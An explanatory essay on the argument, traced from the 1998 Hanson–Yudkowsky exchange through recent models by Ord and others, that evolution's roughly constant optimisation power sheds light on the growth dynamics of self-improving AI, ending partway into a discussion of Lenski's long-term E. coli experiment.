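# Evolution as an optimiser of roughly constant power, and what it shows about self-improving AI

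## What the argument says and where it came from

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits become common in a population because their bearers leave more offspring. Mutations, which are copying errors in genes, create new variants. Reproduction copies these variants, and differences in survival and fertility determine which ones spread. Over nearly four billion years this cycle has produced bacteria, trees, eyes and brains, but the cycle itself has changed only a handful of times.

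Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have used that history to argue about how fast an AI would improve once it could rewrite its own design. The main one is Eliezer Yudkowsky, long a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). He draws two lessons from it: better minds did not become sharply harder to find as evolution went on, and progress should change character once whatever does the improving can itself be improved.

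### The optimiser and its product

Both lessons treat natural selection as an optimiser, meaning a process that searches among possible designs and keeps the better ones. *Optimization and the Singularity*, a blog essay by Yudkowsky (2008), explains the idea with a car. Randomly rearranging the car's parts or atoms would almost certainly not produce a working vehicle, because very few arrangements of that matter make one. An optimiser reliably finds such rare arrangements, and its power is measured by how improbable its results would be by chance. Natural selection has no goal, unlike an engineer designing a car, but it favours whatever copies itself efficiently. Yudkowsky considers the effect similar enough to class both as optimisers, as an approximation.

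The argument depends on distinguishing the optimiser from its product. A cat's anatomy is far more complicated than the process that produced it, which consists of mutation, recombination and reproduction. Even the mathematics of natural selection, though not easy, is much simpler than a cat. The cat also does nothing to improve the process. Its brain learns throughout its life, but what it has learned is lost when it dies, so learning doesn't accumulate across generations of cats. Beavers build dams and bees build hives, but neither animal worked out for itself how to build, and neither could learn to build what the other does. On this account, animal brains contributed almost nothing to the stock of designs on Earth until humans acquired language and writing, which let inventions accumulate.

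A reader who commented on the essay argued that the optimiser only appears simple. The rest of the ecosystem and its physical surroundings determine whether a creature lives or breeds, and they are no simpler than the creature. The same reader pointed to artificial-life programs such as Tierra, which run mutation and selection in very simple environments and tend to stall before anything interesting appears. The objection is fair, because if the surroundings are part of the optimiser, organisms constantly change it, as when faster cats lead to faster mice. Yudkowsky treats such effects as changes in what the optimiser produces. One adaptation makes another possible, but the rule by which variants compete stays the same. This distinction is defensible, but it holds only the method constant. The amount of selection and the traits it acts on can still vary a good deal.

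### Good's intelligence explosion

The claim about AI is older than the comparison with evolution. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. Later versions put more weight on research as a whole than on a single machine. For example, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper, considers AI that could drive a century of technological progress in a few years.

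Good argued that a better designer may produce a better machine, but he did not specify how much better. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrated why the amount matters with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron gave rise, on average, to 1.0006 neutrons in the next round, and the output doubled every two minutes. If the figure had been slightly below one, the reaction would have died away. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, calls the corresponding assumption about minds the proportionality thesis, which holds that a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems that it can design. If each gain yields a smaller one, the improvements may die out. No one has a theory of minds from which to calculate how large each gain would be, as Fermi could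 for his reactor, so people looked for evidence in how intelligence had grown before.

### The exchange of 1998

Evolution entered the debate as a reason to distrust that record. In September 1998, on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, the philosopher Max More doubted that human-level AI would immediately lead to something drastically superior. Yudkowsky defended the idea of a "seed AI", a program built to improve its own code, and proposed that, past some point, each gain in intelligence would make the program efficient enough to sustain the next.

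The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, asked what such a forecast could be based on if not other cases of growing intelligence. Those cases looked gradual to him. He argued that people make the big, easy improvements first, which offsets the advantage of being smarter later, and that whole economies improve together rather than one creature improving itself alone. He added that big, easy improvements are very rare, so most growth comes from many small ones.

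Yudkowsky (1998) replied the same day, in *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, with an early form of the later argument. Evolution made humans, he wrote, so one thing, B, was optimising another thing, A, whereas a seed AI is C optimising C. He added that even if humans took control of their own genes, so that A began to work on B, events would unfold very differently than if the optimiser and its product were the same thing.

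In *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, a reply sent two days later, Hanson (1998) rejected the claim that nature lacked self-improvers. He argued that adults choose what to teach the young, so cultures change themselves and are fully "self-enhancing". He also argued that history shows sudden changes in growth rates, but never in levels. For example, the number of Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe, did not rise a hundredfold in a few years.

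Yudkowsky's answer to this (1998) was that evolution increased smartness, and smartness increased culture and population, but smartness did not feed back into evolution or into itself. If y is the level of ability and y′ is its rate of increase, a self-improving AI has y′ = P(y), because the rate depends on the level already reached. For humans the rate depended on something external, so y′ = P(evolution). Yudkowsky used the equation only to show what was wrong with other people's comparisons, and in the same message offered to bet every worldly possession that a real AI would not follow it.

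A week later Hanson (1998) listed candidate precedents, including the biosphere, the world economy, animal learning, the growth of cities, science and computer hardware, and asked which of them Yudkowsky would accept as relevant. Yudkowsky (1998) replied that he accepted none, and that analogies in favour of a Singularity (the mailing list's term for a runaway rise in intelligence) were as worthless as analogies against it.

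Yudkowsky did not quite keep to this position, as Hanson noticed. In the same messages, he cited the rise of the Cro-Magnons, and a pattern of long stability broken by sudden leaps, as reasons to expect AI to advance in jumps. If no precedent counts, these don't count either, and the forecast then rests on Yudkowsky's own design for a seed AI, which nobody had built.

### Weak and strong self-improvement

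The technical terms for the contrast come from Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), later published in the 2007 collection *Artificial General Intelligence*. The paper divides any process of improvement into an improver and a "content base", which correspond to the optimiser and its product.

In a weakly self-improving process, the improver is outside the content base and its intelligence stays roughly constant. Positive feedback occurs only within the content base, where items already found make further items easier to find. Yudkowsky gave two examples. In the hominid family, the branch of the primates that led to humans, adaptations for intelligence and language made new designs possible and tended to strengthen selection for more such adaptations, but evolution itself did not become smarter. In human culture, knowledge made it easier to acquire more knowledge,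 which led to runaway growth while human brains hardly changed.

In a strongly self-improving process, improvements to the content base act directly on the intelligence of the improver. For example, an AI might rewrite the part of itself that searches for better algorithms. The rewritten part then helps produce the next round of changes, and may revise components that an earlier version had already improved. According to the paper, nothing known in nature works like this, including human intelligence.

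"Strong" describes the structure of such a process, not its speed. The 2002 paper is more careful about this than the debate around it has often been. A seed AI is poor at improving itself at first, so its programmers would do nearly all the early work. One round of self-improvement may trigger a second, but the second need not lead to a third. Programs that improve themselves by simple search may need exponentially more computing for each equal gain, and may run out of kinds of improvement altogether. Yudkowsky therefore denied that the growth of human culture sets a minimum for an AI's early progress or a maximum for its later progress.

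In 2006 the computer scientist Eric Baum objected that the distinction between weak and strong did not look real. Yudkowsky (2006), replying on the SL4 mailing list, defended the distinction but withdrew some of the historical claims. He still held that culture had accelerated, but said "exponential" was the wrong word for its growth. He also said there was no evidence that hominid evolution had accelerated over the seven million years up to the human threshold. This was a large concession, because hominids had been one of the two model cases of a fixed optimiser with accelerating results.

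In the same reply, Yudkowsky also used evolution to answer Baum's description of achieving intelligence as an NP-hard problem. Every known exact method for solving such problems can need time that grows extremely fast with the size of the problem. Yudkowsky agreed that this puts perfect intelligence out of reach. But he argued that if successively better approximations to it were equally hard to find, each equal step in intelligence should have taken exponentially more generations than the last, and the evolutionary record does not show this. He concluded that over the range hominid evolution explored, local search from existing brains kept finding better ones.

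Yudkowsky credited Justin Corwin with the caveat that evolution may have been searching near the bottom of the design space, where solutions are so poor that large improvements are easy to find, and that the search may get harder further up. Yudkowsky replied that an AI would still make an enormous leap beyond evolved intelligence before improvement became hard. That may be right, but the hominid record stops at humans, so it can't show how much easy improvement remains beyond them.

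### The protected level

The 2008 essay brought both strands together using an analogy from programming. An interpreter is a program that runs other programs, which ordinarily cannot alter it. Yudkowsky treats natural selection as such an interpreter for genes, and the human brain as one for science. Genes build on earlier genes, and discoveries on earlier discoveries, but they do not rewrite the protected level beneath them, which does the optimising. For example, discovering Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, did not make the discoverer's brain reason by it.

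Progress can still speed up under such an arrangement. The essay compares this to someone leaping from island to island, where good islands tend to lie next to better ones, so the journey speeds up although the jumper's legs stay the same. Occasionally a product does change the protected level. Cells, DNA and sexual recombination changed how natural selection works, and writing and science changed how people think, though much less than a new brain would. Yudkowsky treats these as rare events that open new epochs. An AI able to redesign itself completely would have no protected level that did any optimising. Its hardware and the laws of physics would stay fixed for a time, but they do not do the searching.

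This argument led Yudkowsky to object to plotting results against time, as Hanson had done when he extended the historical curve of economic growth and projected an era in which the world economy doubles about once a month. Yudkowsky wanted to plot results against the optimisation power that went in, because that relation might hold steady even when a closed loop makes the curve over time unrecognisable. Drugs that each added five IQ points would barely change the protected level, and might shorten the economy's doubling time to about seven years. No single extrapolation could cover both that case and an AI that rewrites itself.

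The essay then took up the familiar objection that each equal improvement might require exponentially more self-rewriting. Yudkowsky answered that natural selection had exerted "roughly constant optimization power" on the hominid line, and that humans had emerged without exponentially longer waits between improvements. He then warned that this was all "mere analogic reasoning", good at best for qualitative predictions, and that other beliefs he had not yet set out had guided his choice of analogies. The last admission weakens the case most. If someone chooses analogies based on their views about AI, the analogies add little independent support to those views.

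Hanson replied on the day the essay appeared, in a post reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He treated the essay as a testable theory. If changes to the optimiser drive the great accelerations, the biggest jumps in growth should coincide with the biggest changes to the optimiser. But Hanson argued that the arrival of humans, farming and industry brought jumps of similar size. He also found it hard to believe that writing caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote did little for crops.

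Yudkowsky replied in November 2008 that growth rates are a poor measure of optimisation. For example, a new kind of wolf might hunt 20 per cent better but burn 10 per cent more energy, and if prey is limited, the better design results in fewer wolves. He added that changes to the optimiser are rare, so most of what history records comes from one innovation opening the way to the next. He claimed only that if history looks like this without recursion, recursion should produce something far more dramatic. Hanson had already asked in a comment why, if past accelerations show no link with changes to the optimiser, we should expect a future change of that kind to cause one. Yudkowsky's reply means that the historical record can't be used as evidence against his theory or for it.

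### Contrast and evidence

By this stage the argument used evolution both as a contrast with AI and as evidence. The contrast shows how progress goes when improvements do not feed back into the process that produces them, which is a reason not to predict an AI's future by extending a historical curve. Evolution was also cited as evidence that better minds did not require exponentially more search. The 2013 report uses both points in its case for an intelligence explosion. It argues that the passage from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the passage from the small-brained *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, a comparison that Yudkowsky calls "incredibly oversimplified" in a footnote. It also argues that humans could not use their gains from agriculture, science and computers to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could make equivalent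 improvements to itself.

The contrast assumes that past optimisers were largely unmodified by their products and that an AI's products would modify the AI. If both are true, history does not bound the speed of a self-improving AI, though that speed would not necessarily be high.

Using evolution as evidence about AI requires more assumptions than contrasting the two. We need to know roughly how much optimisation power went into hominid brains, and we need a measure of intelligence on which the gains did not dwindle. The difficulty that evolution faced as a blind process must also be some guide to the difficulty that programmers or programs will face, including on designs beyond the human one. The evidence therefore relies on a similarity between AI and evolution, whereas the contrast relies on a difference. One can accept both, but not while also holding the 1998 view that no precedent is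 relevant.

An example with invented numbers shows why an intelligence explosion needs both feedback and steps that don't get harder too quickly. Suppose each step in ability takes twice as much search as the one before. An optimiser of fixed power that takes one year over the first step will need 2, 4 and 8 years for the next three. If each step instead raises the optimiser's power by half, the four steps take 1, 1.3, 1.8 and 2.4 years, so progress is faster but still slows down. If the steps also stay equally hard, they take 1, 0.67, 0.44 and 0.30 years, and progress accelerates.

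Either use can fail while the other stands. If organisms have often improved the way evolution searches, then the history of life is not a clean example of an open loop, and the contrast is weaker. The hominid evidence could still hold, because it needs a steady optimiser for only a few million years, and sex and DNA were ancient by then. If instead a changing climate made selection for larger brains several times stronger over time, the steady gains would have come from a growing input, and the record could hide a steep rise in difficulty. The contrast would still hold, because evolution's method would not have been rewritten. Selection may in fact have strengthened. *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which outlines the 2013 report, describes selection pressures as "probably increasing" over hominid history, whereas the 2008 essay called the power applied roughly constant.

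### Four questions to ask of any case

What can a particular process, whether a flask of bacteria or a research laboratory, contribute to either use? That depends on four questions.

1. What does the optimising?
2. Did its power stay fixed?
3. How did the results grow, and in what unit?
4. Did the results feed back into the optimiser?

It is clear what does the optimising in bacteria, but much less clear in science, where it might be the individual brain or the whole community with its instruments and journals. Much of the 1998 disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky was about this question. Hanson counted culture as part of the system that improves itself, while Yudkowsky counted it as a product of brains that stayed the same.

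An optimiser's power depends on both its method of search and the resources behind it, and one can stay fixed while the other grows. Farming left the human brain much as it was, but Yudkowsky estimates that it put about a hundred times as many brains to work. Someone who looks only at the method will call the optimiser constant and miss this growth in resources.

"Exponentially harder" means nothing without a unit of measurement. Repeated doublings of ability are equal steps on a logarithmic scale but ever larger steps on a linear one, so the same record can show steady or runaway progress depending on the scale. Biologists have no agreed measure of design itself. The evolutionary biologist George Williams, whom Yudkowsky cites, mocked the idea of ranking animals by complexity, using the example of the "lowly" liver fluke, which passes through a swimming stage, several forms inside a snail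 and a dormant stage on a blade of grass before a sheep swallows it.

Feedback counts as strong self-improvement only if it changes the optimiser itself. When one adaptation makes the next easier to find, the feedback is within what the optimiser produces, and a fixed optimiser can generate plenty of it. Sexual recombination changed the optimiser, because it altered how natural selection combines and tests genes from then on.

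## How a search of fixed strength can speed up

An optimiser that keeps the same search method and resources can still improve its product faster over time, like the traveller who leaps between ever better islands.

### Three influences on speed

*Life's Story Continues* (Yudkowsky, 2008) divides the speed of a search into three factors. The first is the quality of the search neighbourhood, meaning the designs reachable by small changes to the present one. The second is resources, such as the number of organisms in a population or the computing power available to a program. The third is efficiency, which is how much searching the optimiser does with those resources. Resources and efficiency make up optimisation power, so the neighbourhood can get richer or poorer while power stays the same.

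Extra resources may help less than one would expect. Yudkowsky guessed, without doing the mathematics, that the speed of improvement rises with the logarithm of the population until the population is large enough for every possible mutation to appear in each generation. He was assuming that the benefits of helpful mutations follow an exponential distribution, in which larger benefits are steadily rarer. The best of 1,000 random draws from such a distribution is on average about 7.5 times the mean benefit, and the best of a million is about 14.4 times, so a thousandfold increase in population doesn't quite double the size of the best step. Yudkowsky suggested testing his guess in a laboratory.

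Yudkowsky expects improvement to accumulate at a steady rate if the population stays constant and better designs have neighbours just as promising as before. But the neighbours can also become more promising. "You can even get exponential acceleration without anything meta," he writes, where "meta" refers to a change in the optimiser itself.

Suppose a fixed optimiser makes 1,000 trials a year, and a trial's chance of success is proportional to the number of useful parts available to combine. With 100 parts, 10 trials succeed in a year, and with 200 parts, 20 do. If each success adds a part, the stock grows by a tenth each year although the number of trials never changes. Growth stops accelerating at 10,000 parts, when every trial succeeds. From then on the stock grows by only 1,000 parts a year, unless the individual improvements get bigger.

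### An equation for the search

Let A be the quality of the product and P the power of the optimiser. A simple equation for their relation is

dA/dt = P·A^(1−β)

The left side is how much A gains per unit of time. The difficulty exponent, β, sets how fast proportional improvements become harder as the product gets better. Dividing both sides by A gives a proportional growth rate of P/A^β. If β is 1, a product that is twice as good improves at half the proportional rate, and if β is 2, at a quarter of the rate. If β is 0, the rate doesn't depend on A, and if β is negative, proportional improvements get easier as the product gets better.

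When P is fixed and β is not zero, integrating the equation gives

A^β = A₀^β + βPt

where A₀ is the starting quality. For positive β, A eventually grows as t^(1/β). That means a straight line for β = 1, a square root for β = 2, and t² for β = ½. At β = 0 the solution is an exponential, A = A₀e^(Pt). For negative β, the right side shrinks to zero at the time A₀^β/(|β|P). Since A has a negative exponent on the left, A must go to infinity at that date. The curve has a vertical asymptote, and the model must fail before then.

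A fixed optimiser can therefore produce anything from dwindling gains to an apparent explosion. The cases with β between 0 and 1 are the easiest to misread, because progress speeds up when measured in units but slows down when measured in doublings. With β = ½, P = 0.1 per year and A starting at 1, A reaches 4 after 20 years, 9 after 40 and 16 after 60. The gain in each 20-year period grows from 3 to 5 to 7, but the first quadrupling takes 20 years and the second takes 40.

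### Closing the loop

Now let the product improve the optimiser, so that P = c·A^λ, where c is a constant. The feedback exponent, λ, is zero for a fixed optimiser, and it is 1 if doubling the quality of the product doubles the power of the optimiser. Substituting this for P gives

dA/dt = c·A^(1+λ−β)

This is the earlier equation with β − λ in place of β. A has a vertical asymptote if λ > β, grows exponentially if λ = β, and grows as t^(1/(β−λ)) if λ < β.

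Comparing doubling times gives the same condition without calculus. Each doubling of A takes 2^β times as much search as the one before, but the optimiser is 2^λ times as strong, so the doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. If λ exceeds β, the durations shrink by a constant factor and their sum is finite, just as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … never exceeds 1. In the earlier example, where each step takes twice the work but raises the optimiser's power by only half, β is 1 and λ is about 0.58, so each step takes longer than the one before.

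The table compares three records under a fixed optimiser with what would follow if the loop closed with λ = 1. In every row, A starts at 1 and initially grows at 10 per cent a year.

| β | λ | Shape of growth | Years to reach 2 | Years to reach 4 | Years to reach 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 0 | t² | 8.3 | 20 | 36.6 |
| ½ | 1 | asymptote at 20 years | 5.9 | 10 | 12.9 |
| 1 | 0 | straight line | 10 | 30 | 70 |
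| 1 | 1 | exponential | 6.9 | 13.9 | 20.8 |
| 2 | 0 | square root | 15 | 75 | 315 |
| 2 | 1 | straight line | 10 | 30 | 70 |

Feedback of the same strength turns the linear record into an exponential, but it turns the square-root record only into a straight line. In a comment on *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), another essay by Yudkowsky, Hanson objected that growth factors can reinforce one another in a loop without making growth accelerate. The last row is an example of such a loop.

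The essay adds feedback in the same way. It takes a curve of results against time, treats the time as the amount of research done, and then lets the results determine how fast research gets done. Yudkowsky's example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which he treats as a doubling of computer speed every 18 months. If the chip designers were software running on the newest chips, the next doubling would take 18 months, the one after that 9, then 4.5, and the infinite series would take 36 months in total. In the equation, β is 0 because the record is exponential, and λ is 1. Yudkowsky says that none of this will happen, and uses the example only to show what feedback does to a curve.

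In this model, closing the loop can't slow a process down if better products only ever add to the optimiser's power, and the square-root record speeds up slightly. He is therefore mistaken when he remarks that a process with sublinear returns would become slower once the loop closed.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a close relative of this equation in his book *Superintelligence*, and Ben Hoffman works through it in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*. Intelligence grows at a rate equal to the optimisation power applied to it divided by its "recalcitrance", the work that each further unit of intelligence takes. If recalcitrance is constant (β = 1), intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls as 1/A (β = 0), intelligence becomes infinite in finite time, and if it rises in proportion to A (β = 2), intelligence grows linearly. All three cases have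 λ = 1, because Bostrom's model treats intelligence and optimisation power as the same quantity. Much of the explosion comes from that assumption, since with constant recalcitrance and λ = ½, A would grow only as t².

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, derives the same equation from economics. It starts from a 1995 growth model by Charles Jones, in which the growth of ideas depends on the number of researchers raised to the power λ. Here λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If software does all the research, the number of researchers is effectively the available computing power multiplied by the software's efficiency, A. With computing power held constant, the exponent on A is again 1 + λ − β.

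Ord points out that this describes an "efficiency explosion", in which digital workers become more numerous but not smarter. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on its own intelligence. The difference matters because more workers don't always make up for a lack of ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2026 paper, objects that such models imply that enough first-year computing students could outdo Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher. It therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from its output per unit of computing power on those tasks.

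### What a growth record can reveal

A fixed optimiser has λ = 0, so its record can be used to estimate β but not what λ would be if an optimiser began to improve itself. For example, the linear record in the table has β = 1 and is consistent with any later value of λ. If a later optimiser improved itself with λ = 0.2, A would grow as t^1.25, hardly faster than before. With λ = 1, A would grow exponentially, and with λ = 2 it would go to infinity after ten years.

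The evolutionary argument in Yudkowsky's 2013 report depends on this missing number. Yudkowsky reads the hominid record as a linear or moderately superlinear curve of intelligence against cumulative selection, then lets a mind's own power set how fast it climbs that curve. He expects any such mind either to get stuck or to enter an intelligence explosion, with only a narrow border between the two. But in the power-law model, a strictly linear record with λ = 1 gives exponential growth and no asymptote. The border isn't narrow either, because slower, steady growth occurs at every λ below β, and only exponential growth requires an exact balance between β and λ.

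Even β can be inferred from a curve only if the optimiser was fixed, because the curve alone gives only the difference β − λ. The third and last rows of the table, for example, have identical dates, although one describes a fixed optimiser and the other a self-improving one. Growing outside resources can mislead in the same way. If A doubles every 18 months while the effort spent on it doubles every 36, proportional improvements must be getting harder, and β is ½. Someone who assumed constant effort would conclude that β was 0. Computer chips pose this problem, since Yudkowsky notes that Intel put exponentially more researcher-hours into successive generations of chips.

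To find λ, one has to change the product and see how the optimiser changes. *Sustained Strong Recursion* illustrates this with a saver who receives an unexpected $10,000. If the saver habitually invests half of any windfall, future earnings rise, so the loop from wealth to earning power is strong. If the saver buys $100 of bonds a year regardless, the windfall makes no lasting difference.

Yudkowsky then asks what would happen if Intel's engineers in 2008 received sealed computers from 2018. He guesses that a doubling might take 17 months instead of 18. Ten years of doublings every 18 months would make the computers about 100 times faster, so a 6 per cent gain in research speed implies a λ of about 0.012. If the engineers themselves ran on the chips, chips 64 times faster would make them work 64 times faster, and λ would be 1. A commenter disputed the 17-month guess, arguing that engineers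 could not design modern chips without modern computers to simulate them. Yudkowsky replied that clusters of older machines would probably be enough, but neither had data from Intel.

The same example shows that passing the threshold does not mean dramatic change will come soon. If β were exactly 0, even a λ of 0.012 would produce an asymptote, but about 175 years later. The timing depends on the gap between λ and β and on the initial growth rate.

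Estimating λ for a self-improving AI is harder still, because nobody can run the saver's test on evolution. Giving an early hominid a better brain would not have shown how well that brain could redesign brains, because evolution was doing the redesigning.

### The choice of unit

β also depends on how one measures A. Suppose that someone reports B = A^m instead of A. B obeys the same equation, but with β/m and λ/m in place of β and λ. A product that improves in a straight line has β = 1. Anyone who reports its square will find β = ½ and accelerating gains, and anyone who reports its square root will find β = 2 and dwindling ones. The product and the optimiser are the same in all three reports.

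Chess programs are a practical example. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a fixed difference in rating corresponds to a fixed ratio in the odds of winning. Ord notes that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, which means their odds of beating a given player have improved exponentially. The choice of scale also affects how returns on computing look. Yudkowsky's list of evidence that could suggest diminishing returns includes the observation that exponentially more computing power produces only linear gains in a chess program's Elo rating. The same gains look much less discouraging when measured in odds, because each doubling of computing power multiplies the program's odds of beating a given player by a constant factor.

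Some conclusions survive a change of unit. Rescaling divides both exponents by the same number, so the ratio λ/β stays the same, and an asymptote still requires that ratio to exceed 1 when β is positive. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the substitution B = A^β, which turns the closed-loop equation into one where dB/dt is proportional to B^(λ/β). B then increases in proportion to the total amount of search, so with a fixed optimiser it rises in a straight line whatever the value of β. A straight line is therefore evidence of constant difficulty only if there are independent grounds for choosing the unit.

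Ord adds that taking the logarithm of a measure can remove faster-than-exponential growth but not an asymptote, because if a quantity grows without bound, so does its logarithm. An asymptote can disappear in a switch from an unbounded measure to one with a ceiling. For example, the average time between a machine's errors might go to infinity at some date, while its share of correct answers reaches 100 per cent. The asymptote would mean only that the machine had become perfectly reliable at one kind of task.

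For self-improvement, the natural unit is the product's contribution to further search. If we define A so that doubling it doubles the optimiser's power, λ is 1 by definition, and growth has an asymptote whenever β is below 1. This condition is simpler but no easier to check, because the available measures don't necessarily track A. Brain volume, test scores and chess ratings all rank minds, but a mind that scores twice as high on one of them isn't necessarily twice as good at designing minds, so anyone who uses a record of such scores has to argue for that link separately.

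### The multiplication factor

Yudkowsky compares self-improving AI to Fermi's reactor, where k is the number of new neutrons each neutron produces. He sketches three outcomes for AI, where k loosely means the return on reinvesting improvements in further improvement.

A k below 1 produces an "intelligence fizzle". For example, if an amount of work w produces an improvement of only log(w), adding that improvement to the work barely changes the next result. For w = 1,000, the successive results are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915. A k slightly above 1 produces "intelligence combustion", in which AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. A k well above 1, with short rounds, produces an intelligence explosion.

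The growth curve for a given k depends on the unit. When rounds are equally long and k is above 1, quality grows exponentially if each round adds k times as many units of quality as the one before. If each round instead adds k times as many doublings, the number of doublings grows exponentially, and quality grows far faster. The ratio λ/β behaves like a k that multiplies doublings. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call this ratio r, the returns to research effort, and cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for AI research.

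Unlike in the logarithmic example, the growth rate in the power-law equation never reaches zero. Ord treats this as a side effect of the chosen formula. A more flexible equation can have a ceiling, and real improvement may well reach one.

The reactor also shows that the time each round takes, which k leaves out, matters as much as the gain. About 0.6 per cent of its neutrons emerged late, from the decay of fission products. Without them, k would have been 0.9946 instead of 1.0006, and the reaction would have died out. They kept the reaction going but also slowed its growth. According to Yudkowsky, if the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give a k of 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes.

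### Growth without an asymptote

Ord makes that time, the generation time, central to the study of recursive self-improvement. Under the power-law equation, proportional growth either doesn't accelerate or accelerates towards infinity at a finite date. Ord shows this is a quirk of power laws. If dA/dt = A·log(A), A grows faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date. Starting from 2, A would be about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three.

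A curve has an asymptote only if A can climb through all its levels in a finite time. A growth rate of A·log(A) narrowly fails this condition. Ord suggests that the formula could apply if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had already proposed the same formula, partly because he found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. Smooth equations produce this kind of growth only within a narrow range, and Ord would have considered it a footnote if improvement really were continuous.

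AI self-improvement happens in separate rounds, because an AI has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can contribute. Suppose that A starts at 1 and each round adds A² to it. A then goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. If A instead grew continuously at a rate of A², it would reach infinity after one unit of time. But if rounds have a minimum length, only finitely many fit into any finite period, so A stays finite.

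An asymptote therefore requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. Rounds lasting 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on meet this condition because they add up to 2, whereas the total of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on grows without limit. The gains matter much less, and Ord shows that they can even get smaller from round to round as long as their total is unbounded. Yudkowsky's chip designers reach an asymptote because each doubling of speed halves the time until the next one.

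Li and colleagues reach a similar result with a smooth equation in which improvements take a fixed time to enter use. Any delay, however short, removes the asymptote. If λ/β is greater than 1, the logarithm of A is eventually multiplied by that ratio once per delay. With a delay of three months and a ratio of 1.386, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. The proof assumes that all feedback passes through the delay, so it would not cover a system that could also improve itself instantly.

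How far generation times can fall is an empirical question, but Ord thinks it very unlikely that they can approach zero. Some loops, such as rewriting the software around a model, take seconds, but they cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research and would soon run out of improvements. Training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Natural selection also has a minimum time per round, since a mutation must pass through at least one reproductive generation before selection can act on it. If each round adds a fixed percentage and the rounds stop getting shorter, growth settles into a faster exponential, which Ord expects to level off eventually.

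It is hard to tell from early data which kind of growth is under way. Ord gives the example of monthly growth rates that rise from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent. In a power-law model this pattern points to an asymptote, but if the rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), which has no asymptote. Whether an asymptote exists depends on the relation between A and its growth at every level, including levels nobody has reached, so historical records can't settle the question without a strong assumption about the formula.

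Telling steady progress from accelerating progress takes time, even when the formula for each is known. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who sees every improvement, knows the initial rate of progress and the size of the possible acceleration, and only has to decide whether progress is accelerating. If the acceleration per improvement is one eighth as strong, the observer needs to see about four times as many improvements. Much of the time before the asymptote can pass while the observer waits. In one of their illustrations, where each improvement doubles capability and λ − β is 0.39, only about 9 per cent of the initial expected time to the asymptote is left after the ninth improvement.

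Fast progress could still be dangerous. Ord notes that if AI only made research ten times faster, a decade's worth of progress would arrive every year, even though the curve would keep its shape and have no asymptote.

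## Bacteria evolving in the laboratory since 1988

The difficulty exponent, β, can be estimated from a growth record only if the optimiser's power stayed fixed and someone measured the product along the way. For natural selection, an experiment with twelve flasks of *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, has come closest to meeting both conditions. The microbiologist Richard Lenski started it in 1988 and led it through 75,000 generations, according to Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025).

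### Twelve flasks

All twelve populations descend from a single ancestral strain and live in a liquid medium, where the small amount of glucose limits their growth. Every 24 hours, a researcher moves 0.1 millilitres of each culture into 9.9 millilitres of fresh medium. The bacteria then multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 doublings, or generations, a day. They reproduce only by dividing and don't exchange genes, so all new variation comes from mutation.

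This routine also keeps the bacteria from speeding up the optimiser as they improve. A fitter strain uses up the glucose sooner but then has to wait for the next transfer, so it goes through no more generations a day than its ancestors did. In the wild, faster growth could shorten the generation time.

Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze samples of each population at −80°C. The cells revive when thawed, so an evolved population can compete against its own ancestor. The researchers mix the two in a flask and count each type before and after they grow, using a harmless genetic marker that gives their colonies different colours. Relative fitness, w, is the evolved strain's growth rate divided by the ancestor's. If the ancestor doubles five times while the evolved strain doubles six times, w is 1.2.

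The populations reached 80,000 generations in August 2024, in a laboratory in Texas. Barrick (*Return of the coli*, 2025) reported that the experiment resumed at Michigan State on 10 September 2025, at 82,000 generations. At the usual pace and without interruptions, it would reach about 85,000 in December 2026. Two populations are somewhat behind the others because the researchers had to restart them from earlier samples after contamination.

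### A curve without a ceiling

Fitness rose fastest at the start. Large beneficial mutations produced step-like gains during roughly the first 2,000 generations, as *What is adaptation by natural selection?* describes, and improvement then slowed substantially. A curve that flattens like this may be approaching a maximum, or it may go on rising ever more slowly. Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-term dynamics of adaptation in asexual populations*, fitted one formula of each kind to 50,000 generations of data:

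Hyperbola: w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4431)

Power law: w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950

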